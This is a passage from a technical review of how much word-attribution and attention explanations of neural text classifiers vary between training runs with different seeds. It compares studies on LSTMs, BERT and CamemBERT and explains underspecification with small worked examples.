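| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested | not tested |

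Replacing learned attention with equal weights barely reduced performance on the two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets from their later tests. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The same caution applies to Madhyastha and Jain's attention results on AG News, because if a network performs as well without learned attention, a change in that attention between seeds is weak evidence about its decisions.

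The alternative networks show that a properly trained model can have very different attention with little or no loss in F1. How much F1 falls as attention diverges further depends on the dataset. On IMDB, F1 was still 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615. On Diabetes, where the positive class was the hardest to manipulate, a divergence of 0.646 reduced F1 to 0.690.

SST is the most instructive case because its attention hardly moved when only the seed changed, even though it can move almost anywhere without affecting the predictions. Jain and Wallace's search measures how much attention can differ without affecting the predictions, but only repeated training measures how much it does differ between ordinary runs.

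### Does a second explanation refute the first?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's more philosophical objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". They argue that attention offers one explanation of a prediction, and that finding another doesn't make the first one false. How well this argument holds depends on what the explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, several explanations can be acceptable, and people have to judge them. If it has to be faithful, they accept that very different attention weights for the same prediction are a problem.

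For two runs with different seeds, the objection holds even under the stricter standard. Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "clumsy", and one run relies on the first word and the other on the second. Each explanation is true of its own model, which one could check by deleting the words. The second run's explanation refutes only a broader claim, such as that any classifier trained on these data would label the review negative because of "dull".

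Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights are harder to dismiss because they concern a single network. If its output stays at 0.01 when the attention moves from "waste" to "was", the prediction did not depend on "waste" having the larger weight. The network would never have produced the second set of weights, which disqualifies that set as an explanation but doesn't show that the first set is a good one.

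Wiegreffe and Pinter offer some evidence that the LSTM's learned attention weights usually pick out words that are useful for the task. They gave these weights to a simpler network that looks at each word without its context. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an alternative network. On SST, the alternative weights were also much worse than equal ones (0.592 against 0.812). The exception was Anemia, where the alternative weights did as well as the original ones. These results don't prove that the LSTM itself relied on the highly weighted words.

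They did not report the same test for the eight seeds. If weights from different seeds had guided the simpler network equally well, the runs would have been attending to different but equally informative words. Poor results for some seeds would have suggested that their attention was arbitrary.

The variation across seeds on Diabetes is itself evidence that very different attention can accompany similar predictions, although Wiegreffe and Pinter use it to play down the artificial alternatives. This evidence meets their own requirement, since every set of weights comes from a properly trained network. They write in their conference slides that if trained models can vary in attention while predicting alike, "they might be bad for explanation".

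Later work found more evidence that the answer depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training alternative networks failed to produce different attention in question answering and inference. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) trained LSTM-type classifiers to predict hidden words as an extra task, which generally made it harder to find different attention without changing the predictions. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's work, warns against a single verdict on attention for all models.

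### What carried over to transformers

Pretrained transformers have replaced small LSTMs and CNNs for most text classification, and only some of the 2019 findings have had a comparable test on transformers. Dodge's and Bogaert's groups confirmed that accuracy varies with the seed in fine-tuned transformers. Zafar and colleagues compared gradient explanations between seeds, but used SHAP where Madhyastha and Jain had used LIME.

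The attention result has no direct counterpart in transformers, which have many attention heads in many layers instead of one set of weights just before the prediction. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) therefore examines how stable individual heads are when a language model is retrained with a different seed. The Diabetes result is also hard to transfer, because the standard BERT model accepts at most 512 tokens, little more than a quarter of an average discharge summary.

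Two fine-tuning runs also share almost all their initial weights, unlike two runs of a recurrent or convolutional classifier. The 2019 figures therefore can't substitute for measurements on fine-tuned models.

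## How much do word attributions change between fine-tuned transformers?

Two fine-tuned runs usually share most of their top-ranked words, but how many depends on the model, the attribution method and the text. Zafar and colleagues compared pairs of runs for four pretrained models and concluded that explanations are not robust. Wu and Ong (2021) ran a similar test in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* and called the effect of the seed limited. Bogaert and colleagues trained 200 runs and found so little agreement on one of two texts that they consider a single run's explanation insufficient. The conclusions of these studies differ more than their measurements, although the measurements also differ.

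### Two runs of sixteen classifiers

Zafar and colleagues built 16 classifiers from four pretrained models and four datasets. Two of the models were BERT and RoBERTa, and the other two were DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, smaller networks trained to imitate them. The datasets contained financial headlines, film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and short biographies, which the classifiers had to sort into 28 professions.

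Each classifier averages the output vectors of the pretrained model and passes the result through two new layers. For the second run, the team redrew the new layers' initial weights and trained again. They computed word attributions for a random sample of 1,000 test texts and compared them only where both runs gave the same label. The table shows the Jaccard similarity between the two runs' top 25 percent of tokens, averaged over the four datasets. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several slightly altered copies of the input, and the team used ten copies.

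| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa | Range over all 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.47–0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45–0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.35–0.82 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50–0.75 |

Integrated Gradients has both the lowest and the highest value. The lowest, 0.35, comes from RoBERTa on financial headlines, where the two runs share about half of their top tokens. The highest, 0.82, comes from DistilBERT on IMDB, where they share about 90 percent. They would share 25 percent by chance.

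DistilBERT is the most stable model and RoBERTa the least stable with every method. The paper doesn't explain this, but part of the reason may be how much of each model the team trained. For each classifier, they tried training either none of the pretrained layers or the last two and kept whichever did better on validation data, but they don't report which they kept. If the pretrained layers stayed fixed in some pairs, the two runs in those pairs differ only in the small layers on top.

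Averaged over all methods and models, the overlap is 0.59 for the headlines, 0.62 for the film-review sentences, 0.65 for the full reviews and 0.71 for the biographies. Overlap rises with dataset size, which ranges from 4,846 texts to almost 400,000, but the four datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't establish that more training data stabilizes explanations. The full reviews have higher overlap than the headlines even though they average 227 words and the headlines 22, which suggests that longer texts don't always have lower overlap.

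A method with low overlap between runs can still be good at finding influential words. The team also replaced tokens with a placeholder in order of importance and recorded how many it took to change the predicted label. For BERT on SST-2, it took 22 percent of the tokens in SHAP's order, 38 percent with Integrated Gradients, 50 percent with plain gradients and 61 percent in random order. Integrated Gradients thus needs fewer replacements than plain gradients, but its top words overlap less between runs on the same data (0.53 against 0.63).

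The SHAP values include some noise from the method's own sampling. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), two Kernel SHAP explanations of one fine-tuned BERT model differ clearly, although only the sampling seed changed. Those explanations used 200 samples each. Zafar and colleagues used more than 2,000, which should reduce the noise considerably, but they don't report checking this by repeating SHAP on the same run.

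Other methods may give steadier results. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) estimate how much each token contributes to each layer's output and combine these contributions across the network. They fine-tuned ten pretrained BERT models on SST-2 and report that their method is more robust than gradient-based ones.

### The untrained-model test

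Whether an overlap of 0.68 for plain gradients is high depends on how much overlap a meaningless comparison would give. One baseline uses random word lists. Zafar and colleagues added a stricter one by comparing the trained model with a model whose top layers had never learned the task.

The idea comes from image classification, where *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced the learned weights of classifiers with random ones and checked whether the explanations changed. Some explanation methods produced almost the same picture with random weights as with learned ones. Such a picture can't show what the network has learned, though it may show the outlines of the object in the photograph.

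In the text version, the team took the first trained run and gave its two top layers new random weights. If explanations reflect what a model has learned, two trained runs should agree with each other much more than a trained run agrees with this "untrained" model. The average Jaccard similarities over the 16 classifiers were:

| Method | Trained and trained | Trained and "untrained" |
|---|---|---|
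| Plain gradients | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Only SHAP clearly separates the two comparisons. The two values differ by more than 0.1 in all 16 classifiers with SHAP, but in only 2 of the 16 with plain gradients.

The "untrained" model is a misleading baseline, so the result for gradients is less damning than it looks. This model keeps the pretrained encoder, including any layers fine-tuned in the first run. Where the team trained the last two encoder layers, the first run therefore shares more weights with the "untrained" model than with the second trained run. Gradients pass through all the encoder layers to reach the words, so some similarity is expected.

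The published accuracies suggest that much of the task knowledge survives as well. On SST-2, where guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy, the four "untrained" models score 21, 22, 30 and 80 percent. A two-label classifier with 21 percent accuracy distinguishes positive from negative texts quite well but has the labels swapped. The encoder had already separated the two classes, and the random layers on top assigned the labels by chance.

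This may also explain why SHAP behaves differently. The team reduced each gradient to its length, which ignores whether a word counts for or against the label, so reversing the labels leaves it unchanged. SHAP scores have a sign, so words that support "positive" in the trained model would oppose it in a model with reversed labels, and the lists of top words would differ. DistilRoBERTa is the only SST-2 model whose random layers happened to get the labels right. It also has the highest SHAP overlap of the four, at 0.33 against 0.14 to 0.23 for the others, which fits this explanation but is only one case.

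A test that also randomized deeper layers gave a different result. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and then randomized it layer by layer from the top down, encoder included, with ten trials per layer. Randomizing the top layer was enough to make the Integrated Gradients explanations dissimilar to the originals, with a median cosine similarity near zero. The study kept the signs of the scores, and the similarities varied widely around the median, as they would if some random top layers reversed the signs and others didn't. Whether gradient explanations of text pass the test therefore seems to depend partly on how one turns a gradient into a single score per word.

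Zafar and colleagues also repeated the token-replacement experiment on the "untrained" models. For BERT on SST-2, changing the label required replacing 26 percent of the tokens in SHAP order and 49 percent in random order. They count this better-than-random result as a failure of the method. It is hard to see why, since a network with random weights still computes something from its input, and a good method should find the words that affect its output. The result is better read as a warning, which the team also gives, that a high fidelity score doesn't show that an explanation reflects anything learned from the data, and that researchers should compare it with the score for an untrained model.

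All of these comparisons still rest on a single, possibly untypical, pair of trained runs per classifier.

### A "limited" effect on BERT

Wu and Ong also trained two runs per dataset, but compared the scores of all tokens instead of the top quarter. They fine-tuned BERT for three passes through the data on four sentiment tasks. Besides gradients and LRP, they tested gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the word's own vector, and attention tracing, which passes relevance back through the network using only the attention weights. The Pearson correlations between the two runs were:

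| Dataset | Gradients | Gradient × input | LRP | Attention tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 (short film-review texts) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Yelp-5 (restaurant reviews) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The correlations are lower on the two datasets with long texts, and Wu and Ong suggest that a change of seed affects attributions more when texts are longer. With only four datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of length from other differences between, for example, tweets and restaurant reviews.

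High agreement between runs doesn't show that their attributions are right. Attention tracing scores correlate at 0.73 to 0.85 between runs, yet the method barely finds the words that matter. When Wu and Ong deleted words in the order it gave, accuracy fell at close to the same rate as when words were deleted at random.

In their 2025 paper on stability measures, Bogaert and colleagues object that this study used only two seeds and didn't check whether the runs were equally accurate or whether they gave the texts the same labels. The objection is fair, but the missing checks probably didn't inflate the correlations, because differences in accuracy or labels would normally make the explanations less alike.

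A more likely source of inflation is the way the scores were combined, which the paper does not specify. Suppose a method divides a total of 1 among the words of each text. The average score is then 0.05 in a text of 20 words and 0.005 in a text of 200. If the words of all texts are pooled before correlating, words from short texts will tend to have higher scores in both runs than words from long texts. The correlation would then be positive even if the two runs' scores were unrelated within each text.

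A more recent study found lower agreement between seeds. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on about 42,000 school test questions to predict from a question's wording whether it favors boys or girls of equal ability. They trained two versions of the model with two seeds each. The two runs of each version predicted equally well, but their SHAP scores correlated at only 0.66 for one version and 0.60 for the other.

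They then repeated the experiment for seven other pairs of student groups and reported the reliability of the average of two runs. This converts to a correlation between single runs of about 0.44 to 0.60 for six of the pairs. For Native American and white students, the correlation was about 0.12. This pair had the least data, and the model explained just 4 percent of the variation, so the two runs had learned little from the text that could match.

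### Two hundred runs of CamemBERT

In the 200 runs described earlier, Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned all of CamemBERT's weights on 8,000 articles. The resulting models classified articles as news or opinion with accuracies of 93.1 to 96.6 percent.

The group measured how closely LRP explanations agreed on two short texts that the runs classified as news. They joined 50 explanations of a text into one list, did the same with 50 others, and correlated the two lists. They repeated this 10,000 times to obtain the intervals in parentheses.

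| Runs compared | Text 1 (49 tokens) | Text 2 (51 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 (0.09–0.21) | 0.39 (0.34–0.45) |
| 100 closest in accuracy | 0.13 (0.04–0.21) | 0.38 (0.31–0.45) |
| 50 closest in accuracy | 0.12 (0.01–0.25) | 0.34 (0.24–0.45) |
| 50 most accurate | 0.18 (0.09–0.28) | 0.47 (0.38–0.55) |

Runs with nearly identical accuracy agree no more about word attributions than the full set does, so the disagreement doesn't come from a few badly trained models. The 50 most accurate runs agree slightly more, but the intervals overlap.

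The value for text 1 is very low. Chance correlations in a text of this length have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a typical pair of runs is only about one standard deviation above chance. The interval excludes zero, so the runs do have something in common, but comparing two of them would not reveal it. Measured by correlation with the mean explanation, the two texts would score roughly 0.38 and 0.63.

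Box plots of the individual words give the same impression. Every word in the two texts receives some relevance in at least one of the 100 runs.

The paper also shows highlighted versions of one news article from three seeds. The article is about a socialist opposition motion calling for recognition to follow from negotiations and asking the government to coordinate with the European Union. All three runs correctly label it news. With seeds 1 and 2, the highlights fall mainly on punctuation, quotation marks, the conjunctions *que* ("that") and *et* ("and"), and the first words of clauses. With seed 3, they fall on the political actors: *partis* ("parties"), *gouvernement* ("government") and *l'Union européenne*.

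Someone who saw only the first map might conclude that the model recognizes news by its sentence structure and use of quotations, while someone who saw only the third would probably conclude that it relies on mentions of political institutions. The maps show that the low correlations can reflect differences a reader would notice, not only small shifts in the scores. They were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common either pattern is among the 200 runs.

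Two texts can't represent a corpus. Both are much shorter than the average news article in the collection (360 tokens), and neither is an opinion piece. The paper limits its claim to this combination of model, explanation method and task.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

No formula turns the Jaccard similarities of Zafar and colleagues into Pearson correlations of the full scores, but there is an exact one for simplified explanations in which every top word counts as 1 and every other word as 0. If each run marks a share p of the words, and a share s of one run's marked words is also marked by the other, the Pearson correlation between the two rows of ones and zeros is

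r = (s − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is 0.25. A Jaccard similarity of 0.56 means that s is about 0.72, which gives an r of 0.62. The converted values are slightly too high, because they start from averages, and they ignore how large the scores are. They are still close enough for a rough comparison:

| Study | Layers trained | Texts | Method | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and colleagues | new layers, at most two pretrained ones | samples from four datasets | plain gradients | 0.52–0.86 (converted) |
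| Zafar and colleagues | same | same | Integrated Gradients | 0.36–0.87 (converted) |
| Wu and Ong | apparently all | four datasets | gradients | 0.81–0.91 |
| Wu and Ong | apparently all | same | LRP | 0.79–0.89 |
| Bogaert and colleagues | all | two | LRP | 0.15 and 0.39 |

The two 2021 papers conflict less than they appear to. Both used the length of the gradient to explain BERT's predictions on IMDB reviews, and they found similar correlations of 0.78 (after conversion) and 0.81. One team compared its result with perfect agreement and judged it too low, while the other was satisfied that the scores were strongly correlated. The papers still differ on short film-review texts, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.91, although they used different datasets there.

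The CamemBERT results are much lower, probably in part because the seed could change more of the model. Zafar and colleagues left most or all of the pretrained model untouched. In their 2025 paper, Bogaert and colleagues tested how much this matters by training all of CamemBERT's layers in some runs and only the classification head in others. The explanations varied far less when the pretrained part stayed fixed. For one 51-word text, the top-seven lists from 100 such runs contained only ten different words. When all layers were trained, most of the words in the text appeared in at least one run's top seven.

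The studies also differ in which sources of randomness they varied. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each source. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between top features more than changing the data order or the dropout. The differences were smaller on images. These findings may not carry over to fine-tuning, where nearly all the initial weights are the same in every run.

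Which layers were trained can't explain the gap between Wu and Ong's results and those of Bogaert and colleagues, because both teams seem to have trained the whole model. Text length can't explain it either. The two CamemBERT texts have about 50 tokens each, yet their explanations agree far less than those of much longer IMDB reviews. The limit on how many words an explanation includes is also an unlikely cause, because in a short text from the 2025 paper, agreement hardly changed beyond seven words.

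Three differences between the studies remain. The groups used different versions of LRP. Wu and Ong may have combined texts in a way that raises the correlation. The tasks also differ, because sentiment can often be recognized from obvious clues such as "disappointing" or "superb", while few words distinguish news from opinion as clearly. Loncour and colleagues later examined many more texts and found that the task does affect stability. No study has yet applied one method and one measure to both tasks with the same pretrained model, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

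Even a study that did so would produce an average, which may be a poor estimate for a particular text. In the CamemBERT experiment, the correlation for one of the two texts is more than twice that for the other, although the texts are almost equally long, have the same label and were explained with the same method and the same 200 runs.

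## Why does the same training reach different solutions?

When several words support the same label, the training data rarely determine how much a model should rely on each one. The starting weights and other random choices made in training then influence how much it relies on each. A model with only two weights can show how this happens.

### Two words that always occur together

Suppose "warm" and "funny" appear in the same film reviews and never separately. A linear model gives a review with both words the score w₁ + w₂, and the correct score is 2. The loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is

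L = ½ (w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

Because the loss depends only on the sum of the weights, its gradient is the same for both. Each step of gradient descent therefore subtracts the same amount, η(w₁ + w₂ − 2), from w₁ and from w₂, where η is the learning rate. The sum approaches 2, but the difference between the weights never changes. If it is d at the start, training ends at

w₁ = 1 + d/2, w₂ = 1 − d/2

Here are two runs with different starting weights and a learning rate of 0.25:

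| | Start (w₁, w₂) | Difference | After one step | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | (0.8, 0.0) | 0.8 | (1.1, 0.3) | (1.4, 0.6) |
| Run B | (−0.5, 0.7) | −1.2 | (−0.05, 1.15) | (0.4, 1.6) |

Both runs end with a perfect score of 2, but "warm" is the more important word in run A and "funny" in run B. The difference comes from the models, not the attribution method. In a linear model, signed gradients, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, and Kernel SHAP with missing words set to zero all return the weights. A review with "warm" alone would score 1.4 in run A and 0.4 in run B. But no such review exists in the training data, or in a test set from the same source, so measuring accuracy can't show the difference.

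Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, removes this freedom. It adds a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss. The difference between the weights is then multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, and both weights approach 2/(2 + λ), which is close to 1 when λ is small. This can take a long time. With λ = 0.01 and the same learning rate as before, the prediction error roughly halves at each step, while the difference between the weights shrinks by only 0.25 percent. The predictions settle well before step 100, when 78 percent of the initial difference still remains.

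Regularized logistic regression has a single solution for the same reason. Its loss is convex, so the point halfway between two weight settings never has a higher loss than their average loss. The penalty on squared weights makes the halfway point's loss strictly lower than that average, so two different settings can't both be the best. In the example, the point halfway between the two end states, (0.9, 1.1), predicts equally well, but its squared weights add up to 2.02, compared with 2.32 for run A and 2.72 for run B. Without the penalty, many divisions of the weight would be equally good, although a program that always starts from zero would still return the same one.

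Training runs can differ even when a model has a single best solution, because training may stop before reaching it. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained linear image classifiers while varying every source of randomness. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, but pairs of runs disagreed on 5.5 percent of the test images.

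### Redundant evidence in real text

A review often expresses its verdict several times, although few words always occur together. If several words in a review praise the film, a model can rely mainly on any one of them and still choose the right label. Zafar and colleagues suggest that this redundancy is one cause of the differences they found between runs.

One possible cause is that neural models often remain confident after losing most of the input. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) demonstrates this with input reduction, a procedure that uses gradients to find an unimportant word and remove it, repeating this as long as the model's prediction stays the same. People often can't answer as accurately from the remaining words, but the model still gives its original answer. The paper attributes this to overconfidence and to oversensitivity to small changes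 in the input.

Input reduction only partly supports the redundancy account, because it shows that a few words can be enough for a model but not that several different sets of words would each be enough. One result even suggests that models have a lot in common. When the researchers took 50 reduced examples of each inference label from one model and gave them to a model of a different design, the second model made the same prediction 81.3 percent of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among three labels. A more direct test would use constructed sentences with a known amount of redundancy.

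Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, use a similar idea to explain why averaging the outputs of separately trained language models works so well. According to the "multi-view" theory they cite, the data contain several features, each of which is enough to classify most examples. A single network tends to learn only one of these features, and separately trained networks happen to learn different ones. In their experiments, averaging three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than they predict for a single model of unlimited size trained on the same data. This result fits the theory, but averaging would also help if the models had learned the same features and made independent errors.

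### Many good minima

In a network with several layers, a word's signal is multiplied by several weights in turn. This makes the loss non-convex, and small initial differences can grow. The two-word model shows this effect if each weight is written as a square, wᵢ = uᵢ², as if the signal passed through the same weight twice. Each gradient step then multiplies u₁ and u₂ by the same factor, which preserves their ratio instead of their difference. Starting weights of 0.01 and 0.04 become 0.4 and 1.6, whereas in the linear model they would become 0.985 and 1.015, a nearly even split.

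The average of two solutions can now be a bad solution. For example, (u₁, u₂) = (√2, 0) and (0, √2) both give the correct score of 2, but their average gives 1. This is a loss barrier, a rise in loss along the straight line between two networks. If there is no barrier, researchers usually treat the networks as lying in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

Networks with very different weights can behave identically. If two hidden units in a layer trade places, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network still computes exactly the same function. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. Reordering changes neither the outputs nor the input gradients, so LIME, SHAP and gradient explanations stay the same apart from any sampling noise. Reordering therefore can't explain why two runs rank words differently, though it does make it harder to compare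 individual units or attention heads across runs.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, changed the copy slightly, and trained both versions with the same data order and all other randomness held fixed. After training, they measured the loss barrier between the two networks, both directly and after matching up their hidden units, and compared their internal activations to separate real differences from reordered units. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copy toward a different minimum, but the effect faded rapidly when the change came later.

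Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. This helps fine-tuning, but the stability varied greatly between tasks, and additional pretraining sometimes reduced it. Two solutions with no barrier between them can still have different explanations. In the linear two-word model, every point on the line between (1.4, 0.6) and (0.4, 1.6) predicts perfectly, even though the two ends rank the words in opposite orders.

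D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where the data and the training procedure don't determine which of many equally good models will result. The differences between these models may show up only on unusual inputs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 image classifiers on the ImageNet collection and estimated how much their accuracy would vary if the test sets were unlimited in size. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 points on sketches.

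A similar contrast appears in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), which trained the same language model three times to reason in Greek, varying only the seed. All three runs reasoned in Greek, which the training examples consistently demonstrated. But their average accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, and the weakest run scored about 20 points below the other two on logic problems.

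Fine-tuned versions of BERT don't always perform equally well either. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small dataset for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Excluding variation due to the limited test set, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Runs of the larger model therefore differ in quality as well as in how they solve the task, so filtering runs by accuracy is especially important for that model.

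### Which source of randomness matters?

Apicella and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, though on tables and images rather than text. Their three tabular datasets contained handwritten digits, simulated waveforms and sound features of spoken letters, and their two image datasets were CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The tabular models had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the image model was a 20-layer convolutional network. All of them used 50 percent dropout.

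For each dataset and each of four minibatch sizes, the team trained 100 networks with different initial weights, 100 with different data orders, 100 with different dropout choices and 100 with all three varied. This makes 8,000 networks in total. The table shows the standard deviation of test accuracy in percentage points for minibatches of 32 examples:

| Dataset | Initial weights only | Data order only | Dropout only | All three |
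|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken letters | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Waveforms | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the tabular data, changing only the initial weights produces about as much variation as changing every source of randomness. On the images, the amount of variation is almost the same whichever source is changed.

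The team then formed Rashomon sets of networks whose accuracy was within a chosen margin of the best, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For the tabular data, changing the initial weights usually produced the smallest sets, because accuracy was more spread out. Yet these sets had the highest ambiguity, the share of test examples on which at least two networks disagree. Larger sets have more chances to contain a disagreement, so set size can't explain this result. Ambiguity reached about 50 percent on CIFAR-10 and usually stayed below 20 percent on Fashion-MNIST.

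The team took examples on which two networks agreed and compared the networks' most important features using gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the change in the output. As in the general result mentioned earlier, overlap was lower with all four methods when the initial weights varied, especially on the tabular data. This held for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 percent of features. On images, a stricter accuracy requirement hardly changed the overlap. Similarly, Bogaert's group had found that the CamemBERT runs closest in accuracy agreed no better than the full set of runs.

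The experiment can't show why tables and images differ, because the networks differed too. The learning rate may be part of the reason. It was 0.001 for the tables and 0.1 for the images, and smaller steps keep the weights closer to their initial values. The choice of fixed seed could also have affected the results, because all the runs that varied only the data order or the dropout started from the initial weights produced by seed 0. On the waveforms, these runs were on average less accurate than the runs with varied initial weights at every minibatch size, so seed 0 may have produced slightly worse initial weights than a typical seed.

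The best comparable data for fine-tuned text models come from Dodge and colleagues, who measured performance but not explanations. On each of three small datasets, they trained with every combination of 25 sets of initial weights for the classification head and 25 data orders. On a larger dataset they used 15 of each, for a total of 2,100 runs. They concluded that initial weights and data order contribute about equally to the variation in performance.

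In their results, the two sources also don't seem to act separately. Fixing either one lowered the standard deviation by 0 to 14 percent, depending on the dataset. If two equally strong sources acted separately, their variances would add up, and fixing one would lower the standard deviation by about 29 percent. Most of the variation must therefore come from particular combinations of initial weights and data order, or from other randomness such as dropout. On the small datasets, much of it also reflects failed runs that did little better than always choosing the most common label.

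Some initial weights seemed better than others. One set ranked first by average result on two of the four datasets, second on another and third on the last, which is hard to attribute to luck. The significance tests are less convincing, because they compare the seeds that turned out best and worst. With 15 or 25 seeds, those two will often look significantly different by chance.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when training language models from scratch. For models with 300 million parameters, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, varying both should give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. But each estimate comes from only five models and is uncertain by about a third, so these results can't rule out independent effects.

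### Why one tiny change can be enough

Much larger experiments explain why the contributions don't add up. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness, including tiny rounding differences in the graphics processor's calculations. In the most extreme test, they changed one randomly chosen initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They also trained small recurrent language models to predict the next word. The table shows how often pairs of runs made different predictions:

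| What varied | Disagreement, images | Disagreement, next word |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| Data order | 10.6% | not tested separately |
| Processor rounding | 10.5% | not tested separately |
| All sources | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 10.6% | 17.7% |

The tiny change has this effect because every update depends on the current weights. A slightly different weight leads to a slightly different gradient, which changes the next update, and so on for thousands of steps. In one pair of runs, accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data and by more than 10 after three. By the end they differed by only about 0.1, but the networks were still distinct. Any other early change to the weights sets off the same process, so a second source of randomness adds little.

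In linear models, the smallest possible change to a weight didn't alter a single test prediction, but instability appeared as soon as a network had a hidden layer. The effect also depends on the task. On MNIST, a very easy collection of handwritten digits, that change produced only about half as much disagreement as varying all the sources of randomness (0.30 against 0.56 percent).

Jordan confirmed the result on CIFAR-10 by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with entirely different seeds. But the length of training also matters. Varying a single source of randomness gave 25 to 40 percent less variation in accuracy than varying all three after one pass, but just as much after 64. This may help explain why earlier studies disagree about whether initial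 weights or data order matter more.

The studies also seem to disagree about how long training remains sensitive. Kwok and colleagues found that the effect of a small change fades quickly as training proceeds, whereas Summers and Dinneen still saw nearly the full variation in accuracy when they introduced randomness after 50 of 500 passes. But Kwok's team changed the weights once and kept everything else the same, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training.

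Fine-tuning is short, often only three passes through the data, and starts from a more stable network, so the choice of source of randomness could matter more for text classifiers than it did in these long training runs. However, the BERT results point to strong interactions even after three passes. Zafar's pairs of runs, which differed only in the initial weights of the new layers, might have agreed nearly as much if the data order had changed too.

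## Which texts and tasks give explanations that survive a change of seed?

Explanations are most stable when a single word decides the label, and much less stable when the text contains no such word. Loncour and colleagues showed this with artificial sentences, in which they controlled what a model could rely on. Results on real texts are harder to interpret because those texts differ in many ways at once.

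For each task, the team fine-tuned 200 models for one pass through the data, using RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French. They kept 100 equally accurate runs and used LRP to explain the runs' predictions. Their figures are correlations with the mean explanation, so squaring a figure gives the approximate correlation between two individual runs.

### One decisive word

In the simplest task, the two classes contained the same ten-word sentences, except that one class used the name "John" and the other "James". Every run classified the test sentences perfectly, and the explanations of 80 sentences were nearly identical across runs. The name had the highest score in every run, according to *Explainability and machine learning (for text)* (Loncour, 2025), the master's thesis behind the paper.

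This result is a useful check on LRP because it shows that the method doesn't always produce very different explanations for different runs. It doesn't prove that LRP is faithful on harder tasks, however, and a high correlation is easy to reach when one word dominates. Suppose every run gives the name a score of 1 and the other nine words random scores between 0 and 0.1. Two runs then agree only on the name, yet their explanations correlate at about 0.99.

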